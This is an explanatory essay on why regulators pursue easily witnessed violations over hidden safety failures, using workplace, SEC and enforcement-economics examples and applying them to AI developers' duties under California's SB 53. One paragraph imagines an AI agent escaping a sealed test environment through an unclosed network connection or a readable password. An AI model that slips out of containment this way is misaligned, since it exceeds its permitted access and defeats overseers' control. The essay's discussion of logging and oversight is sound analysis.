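# Why easily witnessed violations get enforced and hard-to-prove safety failures do not

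## What makes one violation easy to witness and another hard to prove?

Before anyone can enforce a safety rule, someone has to notice the breach, and someone has to prove it to an official or a court that was not there when it happened. Both steps are much harder for some breaches than for others. A visible violation is a breach that a member of the public or an affected person can see and document without special access. A hidden safety failure is a breach or defect that people can establish only with inside records, technical tests or expert judgement, and often only after it causes harm. Regulators of workplaces, securities, pollution and city buildings have dealt with this difference for decades. It now matters in artificial intelligence too, because lawmakers in California and the European Union have recently placed duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable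 general-purpose AI models.

### Two pairs of examples

A blocked fire exit is easy to witness. The American workplace rule, in the eCFR's *Maintenance, safeguards, and operational features for exit routes*, is that "Exit routes must be free and unobstructed," so a shopper's photograph of pallets stacked against the door provides most of the evidence of a violation. The violation is also serious, because people who cannot get out of a burning building can die. According to J. J. Keller's *Are you meeting OSHA's exit route requirements?* (2024), a page from a seller of compliance products, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) penalised one national retail chain nearly $800,000 for hazards that included obstructed exits.

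A corroded relief valve is much harder to catch. The valve protects a pressure vessel: a spring holds a disc down over an opening, and if the pressure climbs past a set point it lifts the disc and the excess escapes. In normal running the pressure stays at roughly 80 to 90 percent of the set point, so a healthy valve is shut. So is a valve that has rusted shut. Bukowski, Goble and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valves*, point out that nobody can observe the dangerous state during normal operation, which is why industry standards require periodic tests. They went through 195 tests of used valves at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, and found 13 in which the valve needed at least one and a half times its set pressure to open. Corrosion played a part in eight. (They had picked a narrow class of valve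 with known risk factors for sticking, so the rate does not carry over to relief valves in general.)

One valve in that group passed its test when new in 2001, then failed in 2004 and again in 2007. Even after the second failure, it qualified to go back into service without anyone opening it. The site's staff took it apart anyway and saw nothing wrong. They discovered that the assembler had fitted the wrong spring only while rebuilding it.

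The same contrast exists in AI. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. SB 53, California's AI transparency law, requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model, and they can do so in a system card (statute text at Counsel Stack, a legal database). Anyone with a browser can check whether a model is on sale without the required summaries. Outsiders already make similar checks in Europe, where the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Irish research group AIAL, found 39 summaries and reported that another 20 models appear to lack one, though the second figure depends on a judgment about which models owe a summary.

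Now suppose the same developer tests an AI agent, a model that can run commands and use software tools on its own, in a computing environment that is meant to be sealed off but has a gap. Perhaps an engineer forgot to close a network connection or left a password where the agent can read it. A customer could use the finished product for years without learning about the gap. Only people with the configuration files and logs can find it, and they may find it because an agent has already gone through it.

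### What decides how provable a breach is

Access is the obvious difference between these cases. Any customer can see the exit, but even the relief valve's operator cannot tell by looking whether the valve is stuck.

Violations also differ in when they can be seen. Pallets in front of a door are visible before a fire, but a stuck valve may go unnoticed until the vessel bursts. Even when a test finds a failure, Bukowski and colleagues note, it shows when the failure was discovered but not when it began. At Savannah River the average gap between tests was about 3.8 years. An inspector who finds a stuck valve may therefore have no good way of showing how long the plant had been running without protection.

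The wording of a requirement also affects how hard a violation is to prove. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what counts as a breach, from standards such as "reasonable care" or "adequate protection", which leave that to whoever judges the case afterwards. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) compares a contract for a widget weighing ten pounds with a contract for a widget of "merchantable" quality. In a dispute over the ten-pound widget, the court only has to choose between conflicting evidence about weight. In a dispute over the merchantable one, it must first decide what merchantability consists of, and weight is only one possibility. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules are typically more expensive to write and standards more expensive to apply to past conduct.

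In early 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework called for. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for which dangers it tests for and what safeguards each level of danger requires. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and held that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone over extended periods), which the company believed the model lacked. The system card was public, but a reader could go through both it and the framework line by line and still not know whether a breach had occurred.

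The last factor is the cost of the evidence. The case against a refinery in Ohio ran into trouble over both this cost and the wording of the rule. OSHA inspected the BP-Husky refinery in late 2009 and the following March proposed $2.87 million in penalties for dozens of alleged breaches of its process safety rule, which covers plants that could release toxic or explosive chemicals. Many of the charges concerned the pipes leading to relief valves. Friction in such a pipe lowers the pressure at the valve, and if the loss is too great, the valve may rattle open and shut until it fails. The rule required employers to document that their equipment followed "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" but never defined that phrase. OSHA's lawyers argued that the only practice that qualified was keeping the pressure loss to at most 3 percent.

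BP's own consultants had calculated losses above 3 percent for most of the valves in question, and nobody disputed the origin of the figures. But the industry guideline allowed a higher loss where an "engineering analysis" supported it, and BP had a written policy that purported to supply one. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears appeals against OSHA's citations, ruled in September 2018, nearly nine years after the inspection. Its decision in *Secretary of Labor v. BP Products North America, Inc.* left standing two of the 56 items under review, with a single penalty of $7,000.

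On the pressure-loss charges, the commissioners held only that OSHA had failed to prove that 3 percent was the outer limit of good practice. OSHA's lawyers had relied entirely on that figure and pleaded no alternative, so the ruling does not show that dangerous valves escaped a penalty. Still, it is hard to imagine a dispute over whether pallets obstruct a door lasting nine years, as this one did.

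The evidence was also out of an ordinary inspector's reach. Every pressure-loss figure OSHA used came from a $6 million, multi-year review in which BP's consultants were going through 1,800 valves one at a time. The hearing alone took nineteen days. From 2015, OSHA planned its work in "enforcement units" that roughly reflected such differences in effort. A routine inspection would count as one unit and a process safety inspection as seven, according to the agency's announcement in ISHN, a safety trade magazine. An informal complaint investigation counted as one-ninth of a unit, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Adds to Enforcement Weighting System*. One process safety inspection therefore counted as much as 63 informal complaint investigations. These were planning weights, not measured hours. OSHA moved to a different weighting system for fiscal 2020 and replaced that one in fiscal 2025, but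 the original units show how much other work the agency thought it was giving up when it sent a team to a chemical plant.

### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if the parties to the contract know it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a third party such as a court. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of government contracts with private prison companies, which have detailed terms on food, hygiene, health care and education but are seriously incomplete on the use of force by guards and the quality of personnel. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaching its contract, and Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent.

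Scott and Triantis think economists usually draw too sharp a line between verifiable and nonverifiable facts. Courts regularly decide whether a party used its "best efforts" by weighing the evidence each side brings. In their account, a fact is nonverifiable when proving it at trial would cost more than the contract term is worth as an incentive, so verifiability is a matter of degree.

Lind and Nyström (2007) go further in *"Observable" and "verifiable"*, concluding that if effort turns out to be unverifiable, it is because the parties chose earlier not to pay for the records. They imagine a professor who hires two lecturers for identical courses and can tell that one is working much harder. He has seen the updated handouts, heard colleagues talk and read the student evaluations, all of which he could put before a court. Had he thought ahead, he could also have kept computer logs.

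This argument is persuasive for contracts, where both sides bargain over what to write down, but it is less reassuring for regulation. Unless the law requires a regulated firm to keep records, the firm alone decides what to record, and the records it declines to keep are the ones that might be used to convict it. A developer that does not log what its agents do during testing makes an escape very hard to prove, whether or not it means to. A hidden failure need not stay unprovable, though, because a duty to keep logs can change what a court is able to learn, and compliance with that duty is fairly easy to check.

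A hazard can be observable for years without anyone outside the company verifying it, as happened before a pressure vessel exploded at the Loy-Lange company in St. Louis. AIHA (2022), an association of workplace-health specialists, summarised the findings of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents. Loy-Lange knew of corrosion in the vessel as early as 2004 but did not set up regular inspections. The city had authority over the vessel but never examined it because it was short of staff. A repair in 2012 removed only part of the corroded metal, and a later inspection missed the rest. Five years after the repair, the remaining corroded metal gave way, causing the fatal explosion.

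### Five routes by which breaches come to light

Enforcers learn of breaches through complaints, proactive inspections, audits, insider reports or accidents. In fiscal 2025, for example, OSHA carried out 30,273 inspections. Complaints prompted 6,664 of them and referrals 6,079, while 909 followed a death or catastrophe. OSHA chose 13,962 itself, or 46 percent, under programmes aimed at known hazards.

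Complaints work well for visible violations because the person complaining has to have seen something. They cost the agency little, and each comes with a witness. They are almost useless for hidden failures such as a stuck valve.

In proactive inspection, an agency chooses whom to examine, at random or by estimated risk, and can reach places the public never enters. This suits hazards that a trained visitor with a right of entry can recognise, though the agency has to decide to inspect. The process safety rule dates from 1992, but OSHA did not begin inspecting refineries systematically until 2007, according to EHS Today's *Petroleum Refineries*. An inspector on a short visit also depends heavily on the plant's existing records.

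An audit is a structured examination by someone with access to records, staff or systems that the public lacks. It is the natural way to find a defect that shows up only under test, and the valve-by-valve review at BP's refinery was effectively an audit. But the auditor often works for the firm, so the findings can stay inside it. BP argued that OSHA should not be allowed to use its consultants' reports. The commissioners disagreed, partly because the safety rule required the firm to compile that information anyway and partly because BP itself had put the valve reports into evidence.

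Insider reports suit failures that someone on the staff can already observe. They supply knowledge that an outside inspector lacks, and sometimes the documents to prove it. They overlap with ordinary complaints, since OSHA's complaint inspections include those prompted by employees. A warehouse worker who reports a blocked exit has seen what any visitor might see, while a technician who reports that nobody has tested the valves since 2019 is telling the agency something it could hardly have learned from outside. SB 53 provides for both kinds of report to some extent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that members of the public and developers can report critical safety incidents to the state, and that large developers must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

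An accident may expose what the other routes miss. In August 2025 an explosion at U.S. Steel's plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two people and injured eleven. Manufacturing Dive (2026) reported the Chemical Safety Board's finding that workers had been washing a gas valve with pressurised water, without any formal procedure, for at least three years before the explosion. The practice was known on the shop floor. An accident like this proves that something failed, but only after people have been hurt or killed, and a court may still have to decide whether the failure broke a rule.

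### Three claims that need separate evidence

The complaint that regulators chase what is easy to see and miss what is dangerous combines claims that could be true or false independently. One is that enforcers act on visible violations more often than on hidden failures. Counting penalties does not settle this, because a fair comparison also needs the number of breaches of each kind, and hidden failures, such as stuck valves that nobody has tested, go uncounted.

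It is a stronger claim that visibility causes the enforcement, since there are other possible explanations. An agency might penalize blocked exits because they are common or because they kill people, and both are legitimate reasons. Visible breaches also tend to fall under plainly worded rules and need little evidence, so it is hard to tell which feature leads to enforcement. The Ohio case suggests that visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because OSHA had got inside the refinery and had the figures, yet lost most of the case over what "good engineering practices" meant.

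The most serious claim is that enforcing visible rules reduces attention to hidden safety, an effect called crowding out. It might happen in the agency, if following up photographs of blocked exits takes hours that a refinery inspection needs. It might also happen in the firm, if safety staff spend their days on paperwork for inspectors. The extreme case is compliance theatre, in which a firm produces the signs of compliance without the safety behind them. Neglect of hidden safety is not enough to prove crowding out. St. Louis had too few people to inspect Loy-Lange's vessel, but to call that crowding out, one would have to show that the city's inspectors were busy with more visible problems and would otherwise have inspected it.

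## Why would a sensible enforcer pursue the visible violation first?

An agency has a fixed number of staff hours, and a stuck valve case takes far more of them than a blocked exit case. It can therefore pursue blocked exits and leave stuck valves alone without being lazy or beholden to industry.

### A worked budget

Suppose a visible case takes 20 hours and succeeds 95 percent of the time, while a hidden case takes 500 hours and succeeds 40 percent of the time (these numbers are invented). In 100 hours, an enforcer can expect to win 4.75 visible cases or 0.08 hidden ones. Hidden cases are therefore the better use of time only if each win averts more than about 59 times as much harm as a visible win. Most of that gap comes from the hours, since a hidden case takes 25 times as long, and the lower success rate multiplies the 25 by only about 2.4.

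Some hidden failures carry more than fifty-nine times the expected harm of a visible violation. If a blocked exit carries an expected harm of $2,000, which is the small chance of a fire multiplied by the damage it would do, a successful case against a hidden failure has to avert about $119,000 to be worth pursuing first. A stuck valve with a 1 percent chance of causing a $20 million explosion carries an expected harm of $200,000, so a sensible enforcer should go after the valve. But somebody has to know about the valve and the 1 percent chance before the enforcer commits the 500 hours.

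An agency judged by how many cases it wins doesn't compare how much harm they prevent. With 10,000 hours, a team can win 475 cases over visible violations or 8 over hidden failures, and each counts as one win whatever harm it prevented. The agency turns to hidden failures only when it runs out of visible violations. If the public reports just 200 blocked exits a year, those take 4,000 hours and leave 6,000 for harder cases. Giving staff more credit for slow cases, as OSHA once did with its enforcement units, makes the hours matter less, but it rewards effort rather than the harm averted.

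Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, complained that agencies often seek "numerous, easy cases" to make their records look better. One of his examples was the US Federal Trade Commission's policing of fur and textile labels. In fiscal 1966 the commission inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. That is about $6,000 a case, but the figures don't show whether the commission should have done twice as much or half as much, because they leave out how much buyers lost on mislabelled fur.

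Stigler wanted agencies to minimise the sum of the damage from violations and the cost of enforcement. He thought the Secret Service could already do this for counterfeit money. The public lost about $1.7 million to counterfeits in fiscal 1967, and the service spent perhaps half of its $17 million budget on suppressing them. The service was not necessarily overspending, since losses might have been far larger without it. Stigler's test was whether one more dollar of enforcement would reduce the counterfeit money in circulation by a dollar. The test is a good one where someone can count the damage, but with hidden safety failures the damage averted is about as hard to see as the failures. An agency that has to justify its budget then has little to show except its cases.

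### Can large fines make up for rare detection?

Winning few hidden cases might not matter if each win cost the offender enough. The modern version of this idea comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For a firm that cares about the average outcome and is indifferent to risk, this becomes a simple condition. The firm complies when

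p × f > g

where g is what it gains from the violation, f is the fine, and p is the chance that it will actually have to pay.

Suppose a firm saves $20 million by skipping safety work. The regulator discovers one such failure in twenty and, as in the budget above, wins 40 percent of the cases it brings. The firm's chance of being fined is therefore 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 percent. For the expected fine to exceed the savings, the fine must be more than $20 million divided by 0.02, which is $1 billion.

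If the law caps fines at $1 million per violation, as SB 53 does, the expected fine falls to $20,000, a thousandth of the gain. Forcing the firm to hand back its savings as well would raise the expected penalty only to $420,000. Better detection would not deter the firm either, because even if it were certain to be caught, it would pay $1 million and keep $19 million. With a 2 percent chance that the firm pays, breaking the law would stay profitable unless the regulator proved more than 1,000 separate violations at once, each fined at the maximum.

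The same cap barely weakens enforcement of visible rules. A shop that saves $5,000 on storage by stacking pallets against an exit, and has an even chance of being fined, will move them if the fine is above $10,000. So a cap that looks neutral in the statute can leave visible rules fully enforceable while removing most of the deterrent from rules about hidden safety.

Becker also explained why an enforcer might want to detect few offences and punish them heavily. Raising the chance of conviction takes police, lawyers and court time, whereas a larger fine costs the public almost nothing to impose. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) argue in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that if a fine is below the maximum, the regulator can raise it and cut detection so that p × f stays the same. Risk-neutral offenders behave as before and the public saves money, so the fine should be as high as possible.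 In the $20 million example, a regulator that can impose a $1 billion fine needs a 2 percent chance of payment, while one limited to $100 million needs 20 percent.

On this reasoning, a sensible enforcer could leave most hidden failures uninvestigated, provided that the occasional penalty was enormous. This works only if the penalty is credible.

### The limits of very large fines

A firm cannot pay more than it has. If the company in the example is worth $300 million, a 2 percent chance of losing everything costs it $6 million on average, well short of the $20 million it saves. Fining firms only after an accident makes this worse. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a substandard chemical tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. A regulator who catches the owner using the tank needs a fine of only $1 million, but one who waits for the rupture needs $10 million,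 which the owner may not have. Regulators can keep fines within what firms can afford by proving the dangerous act before an accident, but this is hard to do when the failure is hidden.

Mistaken verdicts also weaken deterrence. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, acquitting the guilty lowers the expected cost of a violation, and convicting the innocent lowers the benefit of complying. Suppose the cases the regulator loses in the example all involve guilty firms, and it would also win against one in ten innocent firms it investigated. The gap between the two conviction rates is then 30 percentage points instead of 40, and the fine needed rises from $1 billion to about $1.33 billion. Mistakes are more likely where the rule is vague and the evidence is technical. They also make huge fines harder to defend, because some innocent firms will pay them.

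A higher fine may also reduce the chance that the offender pays it. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too severe. Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders facing a heavier sanction may work harder to avoid detection. For a hidden failure, this can be as easy as not keeping the log. A violator with a blocked exit has fewer options, because the blockage is easy to see.

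Penalties also affect how serious an offence someone commits once they have decided to break the law. Stigler remarks that if a thief loses his hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. Economists call the incentive to commit the lesser offence marginal deterrence. A ruinous fine for every gap in containment would remove that incentive, since a firm with one small gap would have nothing more to lose by leaving a large one. Smaller breaches therefore need smaller fines, and the enforcer must detect more of those breaches to deter them.

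Risk aversion is another reason for restraint. People who dislike risk are easier to deter, but a small chance of ruin also harms them, and some of them will be innocent. This matters more for individual managers than for a large company with many shareholders.

These are good reasons not to fine everyone the maximum, but they don't explain why fines are often so low. Polinsky and Shavell note that fines for corporate health and safety violations are frequently minuscule compared with company assets. They also cite a 1989 estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33 percent of the harm, not counting restitution, civil penalties or private lawsuits. When p is below one, deterrence requires sanctions greater than the harm. Fines could therefore have been raised substantially before reaching any of the theoretical limits.

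### Police patrols and fire alarms

The budget example left out the time it takes to find a violation. Suppose that one shop in twenty has a blocked exit and a visit takes four hours. An inspector who picks shops at random will spend 80 hours, on average, to find each blocked exit, on top of the 20 hours needed to bring the case. A customer who sends in a photograph saves the agency those 80 hours.

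*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave political scientists their terms for this choice. The paper is about how the US Congress supervises federal agencies, but the terms also apply to how agencies supervise firms. In "police patrol" oversight, which is centralised and active, the overseer looks for trouble, for example by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides). In "fire alarm" oversight, the overseer sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch for trouble, and responds when they raise the alarm.

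McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on alarms could be a more efficient way for Congress to do its job than patrols, whose scarcity critics had taken as a sign of neglect. As Cameron and Gordon (2021) summarise the argument in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, private interests do the work of gathering information, so Congress can stay passive without giving up control. The prospect of an alarm may also keep officials compliant, so a year with few alarms could mean that the system is working.

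An overseer can infer safety from a lack of complaints only to the extent that people can perceive the harm. Suppose that 5 percent of exits are blocked, that someone reports four out of five of them, and that nobody files a false report. If no one has complained about a particular exit, the chance that it is blocked drops from 5 percent to about 1 percent. Now suppose that 5 percent of relief valves are stuck and that only one in a hundred of those prompts a report. A lack of complaints about a valve lowers the chance that it is stuck only from 5 percent to 4.95 percent. An overseer who finds the lack of complaints equally reassuring in both cases will badly underestimate how many valves are stuck. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) analyses the general problem that political control becomes uneven when outside information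 reaches the overseer unevenly.

Cameron and Gordon use an example from the American courts to explain how even an insider's alarm can fail. The Supreme Court cannot easily tell when a three-judge appeals panel has departed from its doctrine, because the panel has information that the higher court lacks. A panel judge who sides with the Supreme Court can alert it by dissenting. But a judge with extreme views may dissent over trivial departures too, until the Supreme Court stops listening. The source's motives therefore matter, as does how easy the report is to check. In their own analysis of elections, Cameron and Gordon find that challengers can be very informative critics of the politician in office if voters can verify the accusation with almost no effort. A photograph of pallets is nearly that easy to verify, unlike an engineer's warning about a pressure calculation.

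Complaints can also distort what officials do. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) starts from the fact that people don't complain about an official's mistake when they gain from it. A patient wrongly refused treatment will object, but one wrongly approved for it won't. If complaints trigger investigations, the official has a reason to give people what they want. In Prendergast's model, a supervisor does best by ignoring some legitimate complaints and checking more of the decisions nobody complained about.

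The model also applies well to safety inspectors. A firm will protest to the inspector's superiors about a weak citation but not about escaping a deserved one, and the people living near its pressure vessel don't know there is anything to protest. An inspector who wants to avoid complaints therefore has reason to cite the blocked exit, which the firm can hardly dispute, and leave the valve alone. Prendergast's remedy would not be enough here, because complainants in his model always know the truth about their own case. People at risk from a hidden failure may want exactly what the regulator wants and still have nothing to report, because they don't know about the failure.

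### When only one task earns a reward

Enforcement may also change how the people being regulated divide their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem for employers and workers. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to teach the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test does not capture.

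A stripped-down version of the model shows what is at stake. A safety manager puts effort v into visible work, such as clearing exits and posting notices, and effort h into hidden work, such as testing valves. The regulator can measure only v. Each unit of v earns the manager a reward a, which can equally be a fine avoided. The manager also cares somewhat about doing the job well, and gets a satisfaction of b from each unit of either kind of work. Effort is tiring, at a cost of

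½v² + ½h² + kvh

The number k, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If k is positive, time spent on one task makes the other harder, so the tasks are substitutes. If k is negative, time spent on one makes the other easier, so they are complements.

The manager adds hidden work until one more unit costs as much as the satisfaction it brings. The extra cost of a unit of h is h + kv, and the satisfaction is b. Setting them equal gives

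h = b − kv

Doing the same for visible work gives a + b = v + kh. Solving the two equations shows that each extra unit of reward raises v by 1/(1 − k²), so a stronger reward always produces more visible work. The effect on hidden work depends on the sign of k. As v rises, h falls if the tasks compete and rises if they help each other.

The table shows how this works for k = 0.5 with b = 6, and for k = −0.5 with b = 2. The values of b differ so that both cases start from the same point.

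| Reward for visible work | Visible effort | Hidden effort, tasks compete | Hidden effort, tasks help each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

When the tasks compete, a reward of 3 raises total effort from 8 to 10 but halves the effort that goes into valves. A regulator looking only at the measured work would see it double and would not see the loss.

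Clear exits and working valves both improve safety, but the two tasks are complementary only if doing one lowers the manager's own cost of doing the other. They are complementary when a technician walks the plant every morning to check the exits and passes the valves on the way. If the technician instead spends the morning at a desk filling in exit-inspection forms, the tasks probably compete.

How strong should the reward be? Let B₁ be the public value of one more unit of visible work and B₂ the value of one more unit of hidden work. If the regulator measures visible work without error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces in this example to

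a = B₁ − kB₂

With k = 0.5, the best reward falls to zero once hidden work is worth twice as much as visible work. Beyond that point the formula gives a negative reward, which would mean paying the manager to neglect the exits. Errors in measuring visible work shrink the reward further if the manager dislikes risk, but a weak reward can be best even without them. When the tasks are complements, k is negative and the hidden work is another reason for a strong reward.

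Holmstrom and Milgrom also examine the extreme case, in which an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. Their example is a home-remodelling contractor who can work on finishing on time, which is easy to measure, or on being careful and helpful, which is hard to measure. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor drop the unmeasured work. If the job is worthless without that work, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus. They suggest this is why penalties for late completion are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, and surprisingly rare in home remodelling.

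These results rest on assumptions that fit some workplaces better than others. They assume that pay rises linearly with measured performance and that the worker dislikes risk, though the contractor result holds without the second assumption. They also assume that the worker decides only once how to divide effort, which fits a month or a quarter better than a career. For regulation, the most questionable assumption is that one person does both jobs. A firm facing heavier fines for blocked exits can hire someone to clear them without changing the valve technician's work.

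Crowding out depends most on the assumption that people do some work without any reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that workers take some pleasure in the job up to a point. If b is zero, a manager whose tasks compete does no hidden work even before the regulator offers a reward, so enforcing the exit rule cannot reduce it. The valves still go untested, but because of neglect rather than crowding out. Crowding out is therefore a danger mainly in firms whose staff already care about hidden safety. Finding out whether their tasks compete requires evidence from outside the model.

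If they do compete, an agency has an alternative to weakening the exit rule. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, and reserve strong incentives for the first. An agency could do the same by keeping its refinery inspectors in a separate unit and not judging them by their case counts. Blocked exits would then no longer take up those inspectors' hours, although the two units would still compete for the agency's budget.

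## Do enforcement records show the pattern?

If agencies gain by winning many cases that take little work, those cases should make up most of their records. The records of American workplace inspectors, American securities regulators and European privacy regulators only partly fit this prediction.

### Workplace safety

OSHA's *Top 10 Most Frequently Cited Standards* (2026) ranks fall protection in construction first for fiscal 2025, followed by hazard communication, ladders, lockout (cutting the power to a machine before anyone services it), respiratory protection and scaffolding. Fall protection has led the yearly list for fifteen years in a row. Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final ‘Top 10’ data for FY 2025* reports 6,992 violations of that standard, more than twice the 3,010 for hazard communication.

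Most of the ten standards cover things that people on the site can see. A neighbour can photograph a roofer working at an open edge without a harness, and a worker can see that a saw has no guard. Hazard communication takes slightly more effort to check, because the inspector has to look for labels on chemicals, a written programme and a safety data sheet for each hazardous product. The list has no exposure limit for any particular dust or chemical, and it doesn't include the process safety rule from the Ohio refinery case.

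Overexposure to silica dust is one violation that enforcement records can miss. Workers breathe in the dust when they cut concrete or stone, and the particles that do the most damage are too small to see. OSHA's limit is an average of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air over eight hours. To prove a breach, an inspector usually has to arrive on a day when workers are cutting, fit a sampling pump to one of them for most of a shift and send the filter to a laboratory. Silicosis, the lung disease that silica causes, typically takes ten years or more to appear, by which time the worker may have left the job that caused it. When OSHA tightened the limit in 2016, it estimated that about 2.3 million American workers were exposed to silica. Citations cannot show how many of them are exposed above the limit, because inspectors measure the air at only a small fraction of sites. Health inspections,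 which deal with exposures of this kind, have long been a minority of OSHA's inspections.

Falls kill more American construction workers than any other kind of accident, so an agency that cared only about saving lives would also write a lot of fall citations. Many fall citations therefore don't mean that inspectors have the wrong priorities.

The wording of a rule can also make an invisible hazard easy to enforce against. Carbon monoxide is invisible and odourless, yet Minnesota OSHA cited employers 175 times in fiscal 2025 under a rule on monitoring it, the fourth most cited standard on the state's general industry list. The rule requires employers to test the air where they run fuel-burning forklifts indoors, so an inspector can ask for the readings and cite an employer who has none, without having to prove that the air was dangerous.

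OSHA similarly lets construction firms skip measuring silica dust if they use the controls it lists for each task, such as a saw that sprays water on its blade. An inspector who sees someone cutting concrete with a dry saw therefore has a good start on a case before taking any samples.

### Late reports at the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the stock markets and requires companies that sell shares on them to file quarterly and annual reports. A missing report is about as easy to prove as a violation can be, because the SEC runs the filing system and doesn't have to show that the company was careless or meant to break the rule. The accused company is usually an empty shell that never answers the charge, so the SEC wins by default and cancels the registration of the company's shares.

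In *Reporting Agency Performance*, Velikonja (2016) reviewed fifteen years of SEC enforcement and found that late-filing cases grew from 2 percent of the agency's reported actions in fiscal 2003 to 20 percent in fiscal 2013. She also found that the SEC counted many cases more than once. For example, if it won a court order against a broker and then barred him from the industry, it counted two actions. The table excludes these repeats and actions against people who disobeyed earlier orders, and separates late filings from the remaining cases.

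| Fiscal year | Actions the SEC reported | Late-filing cases | All other new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 679 | 11 | 394 |
| 2008 | 671 | 111 | 371 |
| 2013 | 676 | 132 | 337 |
| 2014 | 755 | 107 | 400 |

The SEC celebrated 2014 as a record year. Compared with 2003, it had brought 96 more late-filing cases and six more of everything else.

Even that last column includes many easy cases. In October 2013 the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, announced a "broken windows" policy, named after the theory that tolerating minor disorder invites serious crime. The SEC had been bringing one or two cases a year under Rule 105, which restricts short selling just before a share offering. It brought 23 in fiscal 2013 and 30 in fiscal 2014. In September 2014 it also filed 36 cases over insiders' failure to report trades in their own companies' shares. Neither kind of case requires proof of intent. Subtracting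 both from the 2014 figure leaves about 334 other new cases, well below the 2003 level.

The SEC also filed most of the Rule 105 cases in September, the last month of its fiscal year. Velikonja infers that staff who earn credit for the number of cases they bring will choose cases they can finish quickly. The timing fits her explanation, though she could not observe how staff chose their cases. The SEC had a legitimate reason to pursue late filers too, because fraudsters use dormant companies for "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which they talk up a share price and then sell. Between 2005 and 2014, the SEC cancelled the registration of 4,075 companies.

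Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's enforcement director, disputed parts of Velikonja's draft study, according to Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015). But about a month after Velikonja circulated the draft, the SEC began to report its follow-up actions separately. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later recommended that the enforcement division write down its procedures for compiling and checking its public statistics, and the SEC agreed.

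Late filings remain a large part of SEC enforcement actions. They accounted for 84 of the 456 actions in fiscal 2025 (18 percent), up from 59 of 583 (10 percent) the year before, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Standalone actions, which are new cases other than late filings, fell from 431 to 303 over the same period. By comparison, cases about company reporting, auditing and accounting made up 10 percent of the fiscal 2025 total, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

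The SEC's present leadership makes much the same complaint about its predecessors as Velikonja did. In *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the agency criticised the earlier Commission for misapplying resources to raise its enforcement numbers. It pointed to 95 cases since fiscal 2022, with $2.3 billion in penalties, against firms that had failed to keep required records. It explained that fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results.

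New leaders have an obvious reason to favor this account, especially when their own case count is falling. The record-keeping cases are also a poor example of effort wasted on trivia, because the SEC requires financial firms to keep their business messages partly so that investigators can later prove what people said.

The amount of money ordered is also an unreliable measure of enforcement, because one judgment can dominate a year's total. The SEC obtained orders for a record $17.9 billion in fiscal 2025, but $14.9 billion of that came from one judgment over Robert Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme, as Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) points out. In fiscal 2026 the total was $1.095 billion from 348 actions, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026). That is a 94 percent drop, but it doesn't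 show that enforcement became 94 percent less vigorous. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* notes that the SEC now stresses that case counts are an incomplete measure of how well enforcement works. The SEC also disclosed that it had closed 1,095 matters without bringing a case in fiscal 2025, the first time it had released such a figure.

### The fraud the SEC was told about

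Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager, paid his earlier investors with money from later ones until he confessed in December 2008. People had been telling the SEC about the fraud for years, so his case is a weaker example than it seems of a regulator busy with paperwork while an enormous fraud went on out of sight.

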